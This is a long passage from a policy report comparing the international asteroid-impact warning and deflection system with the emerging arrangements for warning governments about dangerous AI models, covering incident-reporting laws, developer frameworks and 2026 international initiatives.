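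Radar might have prevented the alert. It measures distance so precisely that the Goldstone antenna in California could have nearly ruled out an impact within days of the discovery. But someone would have had to notify its operators by about 28 December, before anyone had confirmed that the asteroid belonged at level 1. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would have allowed a few more days. Farnocchia calculated that by 2 January, Arecibo alone could have matched the precision that other telescopes took until May to reach.

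IAWN tested a fix almost immediately, trying an automatic alert and a shared messaging channel when 2025 FA22 briefly reached level 1 in April 2025. That autumn it ran a campaign in which 130 participants practiced measuring the same asteroid as if it were a new discovery. Earlier alerts will produce more false alarms, especially as new telescopes find more asteroids, but a false alarm sent to an observatory does far less harm than one sent to 193 governments.

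The agencies also struggled to decide what to publish. NASA left the risk corridor out of its notices because a line across a map would not show the much larger region of space in which the asteroid would miss Earth. One of its officials asked other organizations not to post corridors either. But the data were public, and an amateur published a fairly accurate corridor. A newspaper then redrew it over several countries that it did not cross, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

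NASA's concern was reasonable at 1 percent, but the real impact corridor ran near cities as large as Lagos and Mumbai, and their governments had an obvious interest in it. The 2021 US notification template has an entry for the corridor. An official map that also gave the 99 percent chance of a miss would probably have caused less confusion than leaving newspapers to map the corridor.

Handling the disagreements between the centers went better. Richard Moissl of ESA told IAWN in October 2025 that resolving numerical differences before posting results had made communication clear and orderly. Borzych estimates that efforts to present a consistent account delayed information by a few days at most. The practice is easy to defend for asteroids because the data are open. If the data were secret, the same delay could hide a serious dispute.

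### Did the withdrawn warning cost credibility?

There is no good evidence that the 2024 YR4 alert made people less likely to trust the next warning, but nobody seems to have measured this properly. Borzych calls the public communication generally a success and found most news coverage accurate, but his evidence is about what the media reported, not how it affected readers' trust. Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing, so the explanation evidently needed repeating.

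Political support for planetary defense held up after the alert. At a congressional hearing in May 2025, a NASA official presented the episode as planetary defense working in public, and one member asked whether the agency should spend more on it. The committee's chairman cited a 2023 poll in which 60 percent of Americans called planetary defense a top priority for NASA, but that poll predates the alert and so does not measure the alert's effect on opinion.

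Karl (2023), in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies*, reports that studies of past disasters and warnings largely contradict the common belief that people panic. That is a good argument against keeping a threat secret, but people may still stop listening after several warnings are withdrawn. Toshi Hirabayashi of Georgia Tech thinks the 2024 YR4 case showed that an impact probability without context may not give the public useful guidance. In 2026 Wier was still preparing a survey of how the public perceives asteroid risk, along with interviews of specialists and emergency managers.

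Officials were also less open about the response than about the probability. Patrick Michel, a member of IAWN's steering committee, told Scientific American that a mission would have left no room for error, and that experts had not really said this publicly because they were "pretty sure the risk would be removed". They were right, but if the probability had kept rising, they would have had to tell an increasingly alarmed public that they had known from the start that a mission would leave no room for error. That could have damaged trust more than the all-clear did.

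A single alert that ended within a month is only a mild test of public trust, because IAWN will have to withdraw most of its future warnings too. Surveying the same people before and after the next few alerts would show whether the public still trusts IAWN after repeated withdrawals.

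## Who would decide to deflect an asteroid?

National governments would decide, alone or in groups. SMPAG can recommend a mission but can't order one. No state has a mandate to launch a mission on the world's behalf, or a clear legal duty to protect other countries. Space agencies have tested only one deflection method, and only once. They have rehearsed the technical planning in detail, but their longest exercise skipped the decision to pay for a mission.

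### SMPAG recommends, states decide

SMPAG's terms of reference allow it to propose missions and suggest which agencies should carry them out. Johnson (2025), in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*, points out that the terms do not oblige members to cooperate on anything.

SMPAG's *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018) describes what should follow a warning from IAWN. SMPAG's members meet, assess the threat and brief the UN's member states on their recommendations. If the states agree to support the recommendations, they tell the UN what they will do. The plan has no rule for how many states must agree, how soon they must answer, or what happens if they disagree. SMPAG still listed the plan as a draft in October 2025.

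*Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) notes that the United States, Russia, South Korea and others have some ability to respond to an asteroid but no clear mandate to do so. SMPAG put off planning a mission during the 2024 YR4 alert, and the paper describes what the public saw as "the activation of a plan to make a plan".

### From reconnaissance to deflection

The action plan assumes about ten years between the discovery of a dangerous asteroid and its impact. It gives these rough durations for the main steps:

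| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Determine the orbit precisely | Months to years |
| Study the asteroid from Earth | Days to months |
| Design and launch a reconnaissance spacecraft | 2–3 years |
| Study the asteroid up close | Months to 2 years |
| Design the deflection mission | Months to 1 year |
| Approve the funding | Weeks to months |
| Build and test the spacecraft | 1–3 years |
| Approve the launch | Weeks to months |
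| Fly to the asteroid | Months to years |

Preparing the reconnaissance spacecraft, studying the asteroid up close, and designing and building the deflection mission would take roughly three and a half to nine years in total, not counting flights and approvals. With ten years' warning, agencies would probably have to overlap these steps and pay for a deflection mission before they knew the asteroid's mass, and perhaps before they knew whether it would hit Earth. The plan acknowledges this and warns that social delays may disrupt the schedule more than technical ones.

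Reconnaissance matters because the push needed depends on the asteroid's mass, which astronomers can estimate only poorly from Earth. A *Reference Sheet* for a 2024 US exercise compares two kinds of mission. A flyby spacecraft passes the asteroid at high speed and leaves the mass uncertain by about 50 percent. A rendezvous spacecraft stays with the asteroid and reduces that uncertainty to less than 1 percent, but it typically takes five years to build, compared with three for a flyby spacecraft.

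The choice of method depends mostly on the asteroid's size and the time left. A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that rams the asteroid. A nuclear device set off nearby would vaporize part of the surface, and the escaping material would push the asteroid the other way. Slower methods include the ion beam, in which a spacecraft flies alongside the asteroid and fires its engines at it for months or years. Another is the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that pulls the asteroid with its weak gravity.

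The plan rates kinetic impactors and nuclear explosions near the asteroid's surface as highly ready, and both slow methods as moderately ready at best. Nobody has ever used a nuclear device on an asteroid, so the nuclear rating presumably reflects how well engineers understand the devices.

### What DART proved

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos, changing its orbit around the larger asteroid Didymos. A NASA probe had hit a comet in 2005, but the comet was about 6 km across and the mission was not meant to alter its path measurably. DART showed that a spacecraft can hit a much smaller target at about 6 km per second and move it.

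NASA chose DART's target and date, and the mission took just over five years from the start of preliminary design to impact, so it did not prove that agencies could deflect an asteroid in an emergency. For a 150 m asteroid, about the size of Dimorphos, with five years' warning, the action plan concludes that agencies would need several impactors, each with at least ten times the mass of DART, which was roughly 500 kg.

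NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) lists the single demonstration as a gap. It recommends more test flights, including one with several impactors and one with a slow method such as an ion beam.

### Is there a duty to warn or to act?

SMPAG's working group on legal issues published an assessment in 2020. Johnson and Kendal et al. both draw on it and find the law unclear about nearly every step after detection.

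Two articles of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty might require a state to warn others about an asteroid. Article IX commits states to cooperate and assist each other in exploring space, but doesn't mention sharing information about hazards. Article XI requires states active in space to report the results of their activities, though only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". A state that found an asteroid with a ground-based telescope could argue that Article XI did not apply.

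The legal group also considered a 1949 ruling by the International Court of Justice. The court held that elementary considerations of humanity obliged a state to warn foreign ships about a minefield in its waters. Johnson thinks the ruling is hard to extend to a natural object in space, and concludes that states have no formal duty to warn. He wants the General Assembly to adopt an explicit duty.

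Such a duty would add little to what states do now, since IAWN's members already share their data. It could also keep a government from dangerously mistaking an asteroid explosion for a nuclear strike. Johnson notes that many witnesses to the Chelyabinsk explosion first made this mistake, and a government that had received no warning and did not trust other countries' data might do the same.

The duty to act is even weaker. According to Johnson, the legal group concluded that every state may, and must, try to defend its own land and people, but does not have to help other countries in any specific way. Johnson doubts that international law clearly requires states even to defend themselves. American policy gives NASA a legal mandate to work on planetary defense, but that mandate creates no commitment to anyone else.

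### Who pays if a deflection goes wrong?

A deflection moves the predicted impact point across Earth's surface until the asteroid misses the planet. If the push is too weak, the asteroid may hit a country that was not originally in danger. Kendal and colleagues report that the legal group called shifting the risk from one region to another "extremely problematic" but accepted that some attempts might do so by accident.

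The 1972 Liability Convention makes a launching state pay for any damage its space object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. But an asteroid is not legally a space object, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the spacecraft that moved it as the cause of the damage. If the convention does apply, it discourages states from trying to deflect an asteroid, because a state that launches a mission in good faith could face an enormous claim, while one that does not act would owe nothing.

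Johnson proposes giving states that attempt a deflection broad protection from liability unless they were negligent or malicious. He considers it implausible that anyone would rigidly apply rules written for falling rockets and satellites. Kendal and colleagues prefer to spread the liability instead. They argue that if SMPAG's members approved a detailed mission by consensus, all of them might count as having jointly procured the launch and would therefore share the liability. They concede that current legal practice is unlikely to support this reading.

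Sharing the cost of any damage is a better goal than Johnson's proposal, which would remove a reason to hesitate but could leave a country struck by a diverted asteroid with no compensation. A country facing that risk would have good reason to oppose the mission. An agreement to share the cost would protect both the states that attempt the deflection and the people they put at risk, although states would have to create it explicitly.

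### Nuclear devices and the test ban

A nuclear device may be the only method powerful enough for a very large asteroid, or for one that astronomers find late. Lubin and a colleague have proposed breaking up asteroids with fast penetrators, which might reduce the need for nuclear devices at short notice, but nobody has tried this in space.

The main legal obstacle is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. On a plain reading, one of two that Kendal and colleagues set out, the treaty bans nuclear explosions in outer space, so using one against an asteroid would be illegal unless states suspended the treaty or successfully pleaded necessity.

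The other reading is based on the treaty's purpose of keeping radioactive material out of the human environment. A year before the treaty, the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton device 400 km above Earth, damaging satellites and disrupting communications and power. A deflection would take place much farther from Earth. Kendal and colleagues think one could reasonably limit the ban to the parts of space that people use or are likely to use.

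The plain reading is stronger because the treaty's title refers to outer space without any such limit. The second reading would also let each nuclear power decide for itself which parts of space are far enough away, and rivals would hardly trust one another's decisions.

The Outer Space Treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, and SMPAG's legal group concluded that a nuclear device for use against an asteroid would count as one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows for peaceful nuclear explosions, but other states would need a way to confirm that a launch was peaceful.

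Kendal and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could approve a single use of the nuclear option under criteria that states had already agreed on. This seems the most practical solution, though any permanent member could veto it. They cite a warning from the planetary scientist David Morrison that relying on emergency exceptions to the treaties might itself harm global security. In October 2025, SMPAG was still collecting existing literature for its study of the nuclear option.

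### Could someone aim an asteroid at an enemy?

In principle, the technology that pushes an asteroid away from Earth could push another one toward it. Kendal and colleagues, citing Morrison, say that practical constraints have "mostly" discredited the fear of such an attack. An attacker would need an asteroid that already passed close to Earth, years of work, and far more accuracy than a defender, who only has to make the asteroid miss. Observatories in other countries could probably see the orbit changing. A state able to do all this would already have faster and more reliable weapons.

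Deflection equipment could threaten satellites much sooner. A kinetic impactor and its rocket resemble an anti-satellite weapon. A laser that can heat an asteroid's surface could damage a satellite, and a nuclear device could disrupt an enemy's communications. In one sign of the military connection, China's agency for defense science and industry reportedly advertised for planetary defense experts during the 2024 YR4 alert. Kendal and colleagues recommend joint civilian and military oversight of this technology, with civilian space agencies leading the public discussion.

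A badly planned deflection could also cause harm by accident if it sent the asteroid through a gravitational keyhole. Keyholes are small regions of space near Earth where the planet's gravity would bend an asteroid's path toward a collision on a later pass.

### The 2025 exercise

SMPAG rehearsed a response before the May 2025 Planetary Defense Conference in South Africa. The exercise began on 1 August 2024 with a mock warning from IAWN that a fictional asteroid, 2024 PDC25, had a 1.6 percent chance of hitting Earth on 24 April 2041. The asteroid was probably between 90 and 160 m across.

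SMPAG's members met online every Friday. SMPAG divided the task into six work packages:

- mission scenarios for reconnaissance
- mission scenarios for deflection
- spacecraft and instruments for reconnaissance
- spacecraft and instruments for deflection
- costs
- communication

*Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in detail. In practice, one team coordinated by ESA handled both kinds of mission scenario. Most of its members came from the American, Italian, British and ESA delegations.

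By early October the fictional impact probability had risen to 10 percent. The teams calculated that, if the asteroid was really on course to hit, the figure would reach 40 percent by the end of 2024 and 100 percent by August 2025. On 10 October SMPAG made its first recommendations:

1. Start designing a fast flyby mission.
2. Consider diverting a spacecraft already in flight.
3. Start designing a rendezvous mission.
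4. Start designing deflection missions that use kinetic impactors and ion beams.
5. Run detailed simulations of breaking up the asteroid.

The missions on this list needed only early design work, which is much cheaper than building spacecraft. At a 10 percent chance of impact, starting this work is a good way to save time without committing billions of dollars. The teams had also studied nuclear devices, but the recommendations did not include them.

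The second mock notice came on 16 December 2024 and moved the scenario forward to April 2028, just after a spacecraft had flown past the asteroid. IAWN's *Updated potential for impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25* put the chance of impact at 100 percent, somewhere along a 470 km strip across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The asteroid was about 150 m across, and the damage would most likely affect between 260,000 and 740,000 people.

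SMPAG's teams now had to choose which way to move the predicted impact point. Moving it north would take a shift of 7,370 km, but an incomplete deflection could drop the asteroid on densely populated parts of Africa or Europe. Moving it south would take a shift of 15,352 km, mostly over ocean and thinly populated land.

| Method | Spacecraft for a northward push | Spacecraft for a southward push |
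|---|---|---|
| Kinetic impactors | Not possible | 4–7, plus a rendezvous spacecraft to measure the results |
| Ion beam | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Nuclear device | 1, carrying several charges | 1, carrying several charges |

A rough calculation shows why the southward push needed so many impactors. Suppose that a spacecraft like DART hit this asteroid, which had a mass of about 3.9 billion kg, in October 2032. The change in the asteroid's speed is the spacecraft's momentum divided by the asteroid's mass:

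(500 kg × 6,000 m/s) ÷ 3,900,000,000 kg ≈ 0.00077 m/s

By a common rule of thumb, the asteroid then drifts from its old position by about three times this speed multiplied by the time left. The 8.5 years until impact are about 268 million seconds:

3 × 0.00077 m/s × 268,000,000 s ≈ 620 km

The southward push required about 25 times as much. Debris thrown off by the collision would add to the push, and heavier spacecraft would help. But hitting the asteroid too hard could break it apart, so the teams planned several smaller impacts.

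In its final recommendations, SMPAG mostly asked governments to decide whether to push the asteroid north or south, whether to deflect it fully or partially, and which method to use. A partial southward push would need only two ion-beam spacecraft, but the asteroid would still hit Earth. Cano and colleagues consider this option reasonable if studies show that the impact would not badly damage Antarctic ice or send dangerous tsunamis to nearby coasts. SMPAG was right to leave these choices to governments, because engineers have no special authority to decide which people should face more risk.

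### Where coordination failed

The exercise's main weakness was its jump from 2024 to 2028. The teams assumed that governments had paid for the flyby and started building the rendezvous and deflection spacecraft, all on schedule. SMPAG therefore never had to find out who would pay, or what would happen if a major space power refused. Exercises for AI emergencies should not skip these questions.

Even the technical work was incomplete. SMPAG's *Summary of Ad Hoc Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that NASA's delegate found the division into work packages very valuable, but Germany's delegate pointed out that some work, including the choice of instruments, never reached a conclusion. Delegates had done the exercise on top of their regular jobs. A real threat could last more than a decade, so agencies would need to assign people to it full-time.

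SMPAG's October 2025 meeting identified two further lessons. Members needed a shared data folder and common templates to check one another's results, and they agreed to keep using the folder ESA had provided. They also agreed that the legal group's coordinator should take part in future exercises from the beginning. Her funding had run out in August 2024, the month the exercise started. Half of SMPAG's 20 members, including China, Russia and Japan, still had no representative in the legal group, so even a unanimous legal opinion would have lacked input from three of the leading space powers.

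### Money in the US exercise, and plans for 2027

An exercise held by NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency had already examined the question of funding. It took place in Laurel, Maryland, on 2 and 3 April 2024, with about 95 participants, including representatives of the UN, ESA, IAWN and SMPAG. In the scenario, an asteroid between 60 and 800 m across had a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth in July 2038, and astronomers could not observe it again for seven months. The organizers kept the scenario at that point for both days.

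Participants developed three options for senior officials:

- wait for new telescope observations in November 2024
- start a flyby mission at once, for about $200 million to $400 million
- start a rendezvous mission at once, for $800 million to $1 billion, with the option to add deflection equipment for another $200 million to $300 million

Many participants in the exercise wanted more information as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would fund a mission without clearer evidence of the danger. Daly, an organizer, told Michigan Public (2024) that technical experts had tended to assume money would be no obstacle in such a crisis, but in this exercise "cost was a concern". Agencies could therefore miss their best launch date because they lacked the information the mission would have collected.

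NASA found that not all participants understood SMPAG's role, and that the process for choosing missions was unclear within the United States and internationally. NASA's report recommends agreeing in advance on deadlines and criteria for governments' decisions. The deadlines may be the most useful addition to SMPAG's plan, since they would show governments what they lose by waiting.

The next conference is in Montreal in May 2027, and its exercise is already under way. IAWN's *Update on Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2026 PDC27* (2026), a mock notice dated 1 August, gives a fictional asteroid about 80 m across a 19 percent chance of hitting Earth on 10 July 2038, up from 16 percent two weeks earlier. The risk corridor crosses the United States, Canada, Spain, France, Italy, Greece and Turkey. The chance that the asteroid will hit Earth and damage a populated area is about 10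 percent.

In the story, the asteroid is too close to the Sun to observe until December 2026. The probability of impact is already above the threshold for emergency planning on the ground. According to the notice, blast damage would probably reach 35 to 50 km from the explosion, and possibly 100 km.

### A binding agreement or a decision on the day?

Kendal and colleagues argue that the present system is too weak to handle a real threat because it can't commit anyone to act. They want an agreement that would make some duties and prohibitions enforceable but still let states negotiate the details of each case. It would cover companies as well as governments. Regions in danger could request help and would have a right to receive it, and countries that can't launch spacecraft would have a say in decisions. They would not amend the Outer Space Treaty, because reopening it might invite unrelated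 political changes.

The alternative is to wait until a threat appears and let the states capable of responding decide. Johnson makes much of the case for this, although he also wants clearer legal duties. Delay makes deflection harder, and only a few states could launch a mission. He quotes a World Health Organization official's advice from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that "speed trumps perfection", and suggests that other countries should respect an honest attempt at rescue. A small coalition could also choose a method to suit the asteroid, while treaty negotiators would have to write rules for threats they could not foresee. Even Kendal and colleagues expect that a threatened state would act alone if it did not trust others to help.

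Such a coalition would have little democratic legitimacy. In the 2025 exercise, the asteroid was heading for Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but SMPAG has no African members. A few foreign governments would have chosen whether to move the danger north across other African countries or south toward the ocean. The people in the asteroid's path could not have voted those governments out, and their own governments would have had no formal say. This objection also applies to a treaty if the space powers write it and other countries only sign it. Giving every government a seat would help, though some governments do not represent their people well.

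A narrow agreement would be better than a comprehensive treaty or no agreement. States could settle in advance how to share liability, when the Security Council should consider a nuclear device, and by what date governments must answer a recommendation from SMPAG. Countries in the risk corridor, and those the impact point might cross during a deflection, should have a right to help choose the direction of the deflection. None should have a veto, because a single refusal could then leave everyone else to suffer the impact. The agreement would barely slow down the states capable of deflecting the asteroid, since they would still choose and fly the mission. States could also negotiate it while no particular country was in danger.

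## What warning arrangements exist for dangerous AI?

No international body warns governments when an AI model becomes dangerous. Developers test their own models, and a few jurisdictions require them to report serious incidents to regulators within days or weeks. But none of these rules requires the government that receives a report to warn other countries. Of the international initiatives that leaders launched in late 2026, only the Paris Call promises shared alerts, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

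### Who detects, who hears and who decides

This table sets the main AI arrangements of December 2026 beside the asteroid system.

| Arrangement | Who detects | What sets off a notice | Recipient and deadline | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer | A capability threshold that the developer chose | Whomever the developer chooses; no common deadline | The developer |
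| California's SB 53 | The developer | A serious safety incident | State government; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer and the state |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A safety incident | State authorities; 72 hours | The developer and the state |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer | A serious incident | EU regulators; 2 days for the gravest damage to infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer and EU regulators |
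| China's emergency-response system | AI service providers and the authorities | A security incident, graded at one of four levels | Chinese authorities | Providers and the authorities |
| Network of government AI institutes | National institutes, in joint tests | No agreed trigger | No formal notice | Each government |
| Asteroid warning | Observatories and three calculation centers | More than a 1% chance of impact by an object over 10 m | All UN member states, through UNOOSA | States, with SMPAG's advice |

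### Developers' own frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for, where its capability thresholds lie and what safeguards it will add if a model crosses one. Leading developers made joint commitments along these lines at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed their own commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterward.

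These frameworks mainly govern a company's own conduct. Unless a company also promises to inform a government, it can follow its framework without warning anyone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* mentions reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities but did not publish the results. Other governments therefore can't tell whether the tests found anything worrying.

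A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer to a warning system, with "yellow lines" as early indicators and "red lines" marking unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. The framework is an example that developers can adopt voluntarily. But a yellow line would be a natural point at which to notify governments, since the model would not yet call for drastic action.

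AI developers sometimes let outsiders check their work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without permission, but Anthropic can make it withhold some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of the model's design (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). This is a real second opinion, but it required Anthropic's invitation, whereas astronomers can check another observatory's measurements of an asteroid without its permission.

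### Incident laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a 72-hour reporting deadline. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any covered developer, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to report something embarrassing.

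The EU's AI Act puts binding obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them, and a developer that doesn't sign it must show that it complies in some other way. Under the code, developers have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have their own deadlines. Reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

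An example shows how these deadlines would work together. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an American developer discovers that attackers used its model to wreck several European power stations. The developer has signed the EU code, and the attack counts as a reportable incident under all three sets of rules. It would have to report by these dates:

- 3 March to EU regulators
- 4 March to New York
- 16 March to California, or 2 March if lives were still in imminent danger

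Power stations in Brazil, Kenya and India might have the same weaknesses, but these rules would never entitle those countries to a notice.

The laws are also better suited to reporting harm than to warning of it. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event that has consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a developer found in testing that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon, nobody would yet have been hurt, so the deadline for reporting an incident might never apply. The equivalent for asteroids would be requiring observatories to report explosions in the atmosphere but not approaching objects.

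The EU code requires developers to define tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must also estimate when they might build a model that goes beyond their highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare. No other arrangement in the table provides this kind of lead time, although the estimate comes from the company building the model.

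The EU rules also apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe, so EU regulators can receive reports about models built in California or Shanghai. Governments that control access to a large market can require warnings as a condition of entry, but most countries don't have that much leverage.

### China's emergency-response plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

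Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, prepare for emergencies, act quickly when one occurs, and review their response afterward.

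Since 2023, China has also required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The authorities can therefore learn about a model before the public uses it.

On paper, this covers more of the steps from detection to recovery than the American state laws do, but it is weaker on which risks to look for. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that the existing measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A check on whether a chatbot upholds "core socialist values" could easily miss the chatbot's ability to help design a pathogen. The paper recommends requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain frameworks with capability thresholds.

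The plans are also domestic. They might help the Chinese government learn early about a dangerous Chinese model, but they don't commit the government to telling anyone else.

### The network of government institutes

Several governments have set up their own institutes to test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on its evaluations of more than 30 systems. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 introduced a voluntary framework that encourages developers to submit frontier models for government review before launch.

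These institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. As its new name suggests, the network works on measuring and evaluating AI. Members held a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025, and in February 2026 the network published its members' points of agreement on automated evaluations.

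The network is the closest existing AI equivalent to the three centers that calculate asteroid impact probabilities. It brings together public experts from different countries who can compare methods on the same problem. But the asteroid centers compare their results for each threatening object, and IAWN warns governments when those results agree. The institutes' joint exercises instead help them improve their methods. The network has no agreed threshold at which its members would jointly declare a model dangerous, and no formal channel for telling other states.

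Members may not accept one another's findings. Qiao and colleagues point out that the same model can get different results from different benchmarks and testing teams. They suggest starting with joint evaluations and only gradually exploring whether countries could recognize each other's results.

### Political promises, from Washington to Manchester

Governments, companies and international officials have made several declarations about AI safety, but none requires one state to warn another.

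| Initiative | Who is behind it | What it offers on warning | Duty to warn other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | International cooperation in general | No |
| Shanghai chair's statement, July 2026 | Chair of a high-level AI conference | A call for early warning and international crisis management | No |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Controls and audits inside companies | No |
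| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Shared alerts about serious incidents | No; a promise without deadlines |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November 2026 | The UN secretary-general | A request for a global framework within a year | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | The UK, for its G20 presidency in 2027 | Disclosure of risks and incidents | No; states have still to negotiate it |
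| Hotline proposal, 5 December 2026 | The head of MI6 | Crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China | No |

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between the president and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its main elements are layered controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, with federal legislation possible later (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

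The accord could still improve detection. In early December the White House announced that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). A competent auditor might catch a danger that a company's own staff had missed or played down. Other countries would hear about it only if the company or the US government told them.

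The Paris Call comes closest to international notification. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

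The companies' signatures may matter more than the states', because companies usually find out about a problem first. If OpenAI alerted the French government directly, the US government's decision to stay out would not matter. But signatories who disagree about what counts as serious could send very different alerts while all keeping the promise.

The other two November initiatives are at an earlier stage. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A year would be very fast, since the equivalent process in planetary defense took 14. The British government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the Manchester Compact as covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks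 and beneficial use. Disclosure could mean notifying other governments or only publishing information at home, and the compact will contribute to international warning only if other governments are notified.

China has backed a separate institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. The chair's statement from a concurrent conference there called for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". With this organization, a French-led declaration and a British plan for the G20, states may end up with several partial channels for AI rather than a single one like the asteroid channel, which includes all the leading space powers.

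### The UN's scientists and its Global Dialogue

The UN now has a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a forum in which states can discuss the panel's findings. The panel consists of independent scientists and other experts from all five UN regions. The UN released the panel's *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities.

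The panel also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence too late to act. Astronomers face a milder version of this problem. They can usually predict when the next observations will come and how much those will reduce the uncertainty, so SMPAG could reasonably put off planning a mission against 2024 YR4 until the spring. Nobody can yet make such predictions about evidence of a new AI capability.

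An annual assessment is also too slow to serve as an alert. The panel's next report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, and developers may release several generations of models before then. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which could reach governments sooner. But its job is to describe AI as a whole, and it has no equivalent of the risk lists that the asteroid centers update for each object.

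The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador called it the first UN platform for discussing AI governance. Her fellow co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, noted that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries, the United States and China (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Most of the participating states therefore have no frontier developer of their own to question and no frontier model to inspect before release.

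The Dialogue could eventually give every member state a chance to question experts on AI, as the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee does for asteroids. It does not yet have a warning network or planning group for states to question.

At the Geneva meeting, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report calling for firmer rules, including mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents within about 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). The report also suggests extra safety measures for any model whose training took more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. States could agree on such a figure more easily than on a list of dangerous abilities, but the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

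### The case for crisis hotlines

Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, bases her argument for hotlines on the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026), she told the Doha Forum in Qatar that hostile acts short of war have no established norms, so states struggle to know when to act and how to respond. She warned that adding increasingly autonomous tools to such conflict could create "unprecedented danger". She also spoke of the value of "quiet channels" to adversaries, who are often just as worried about the changes under way.

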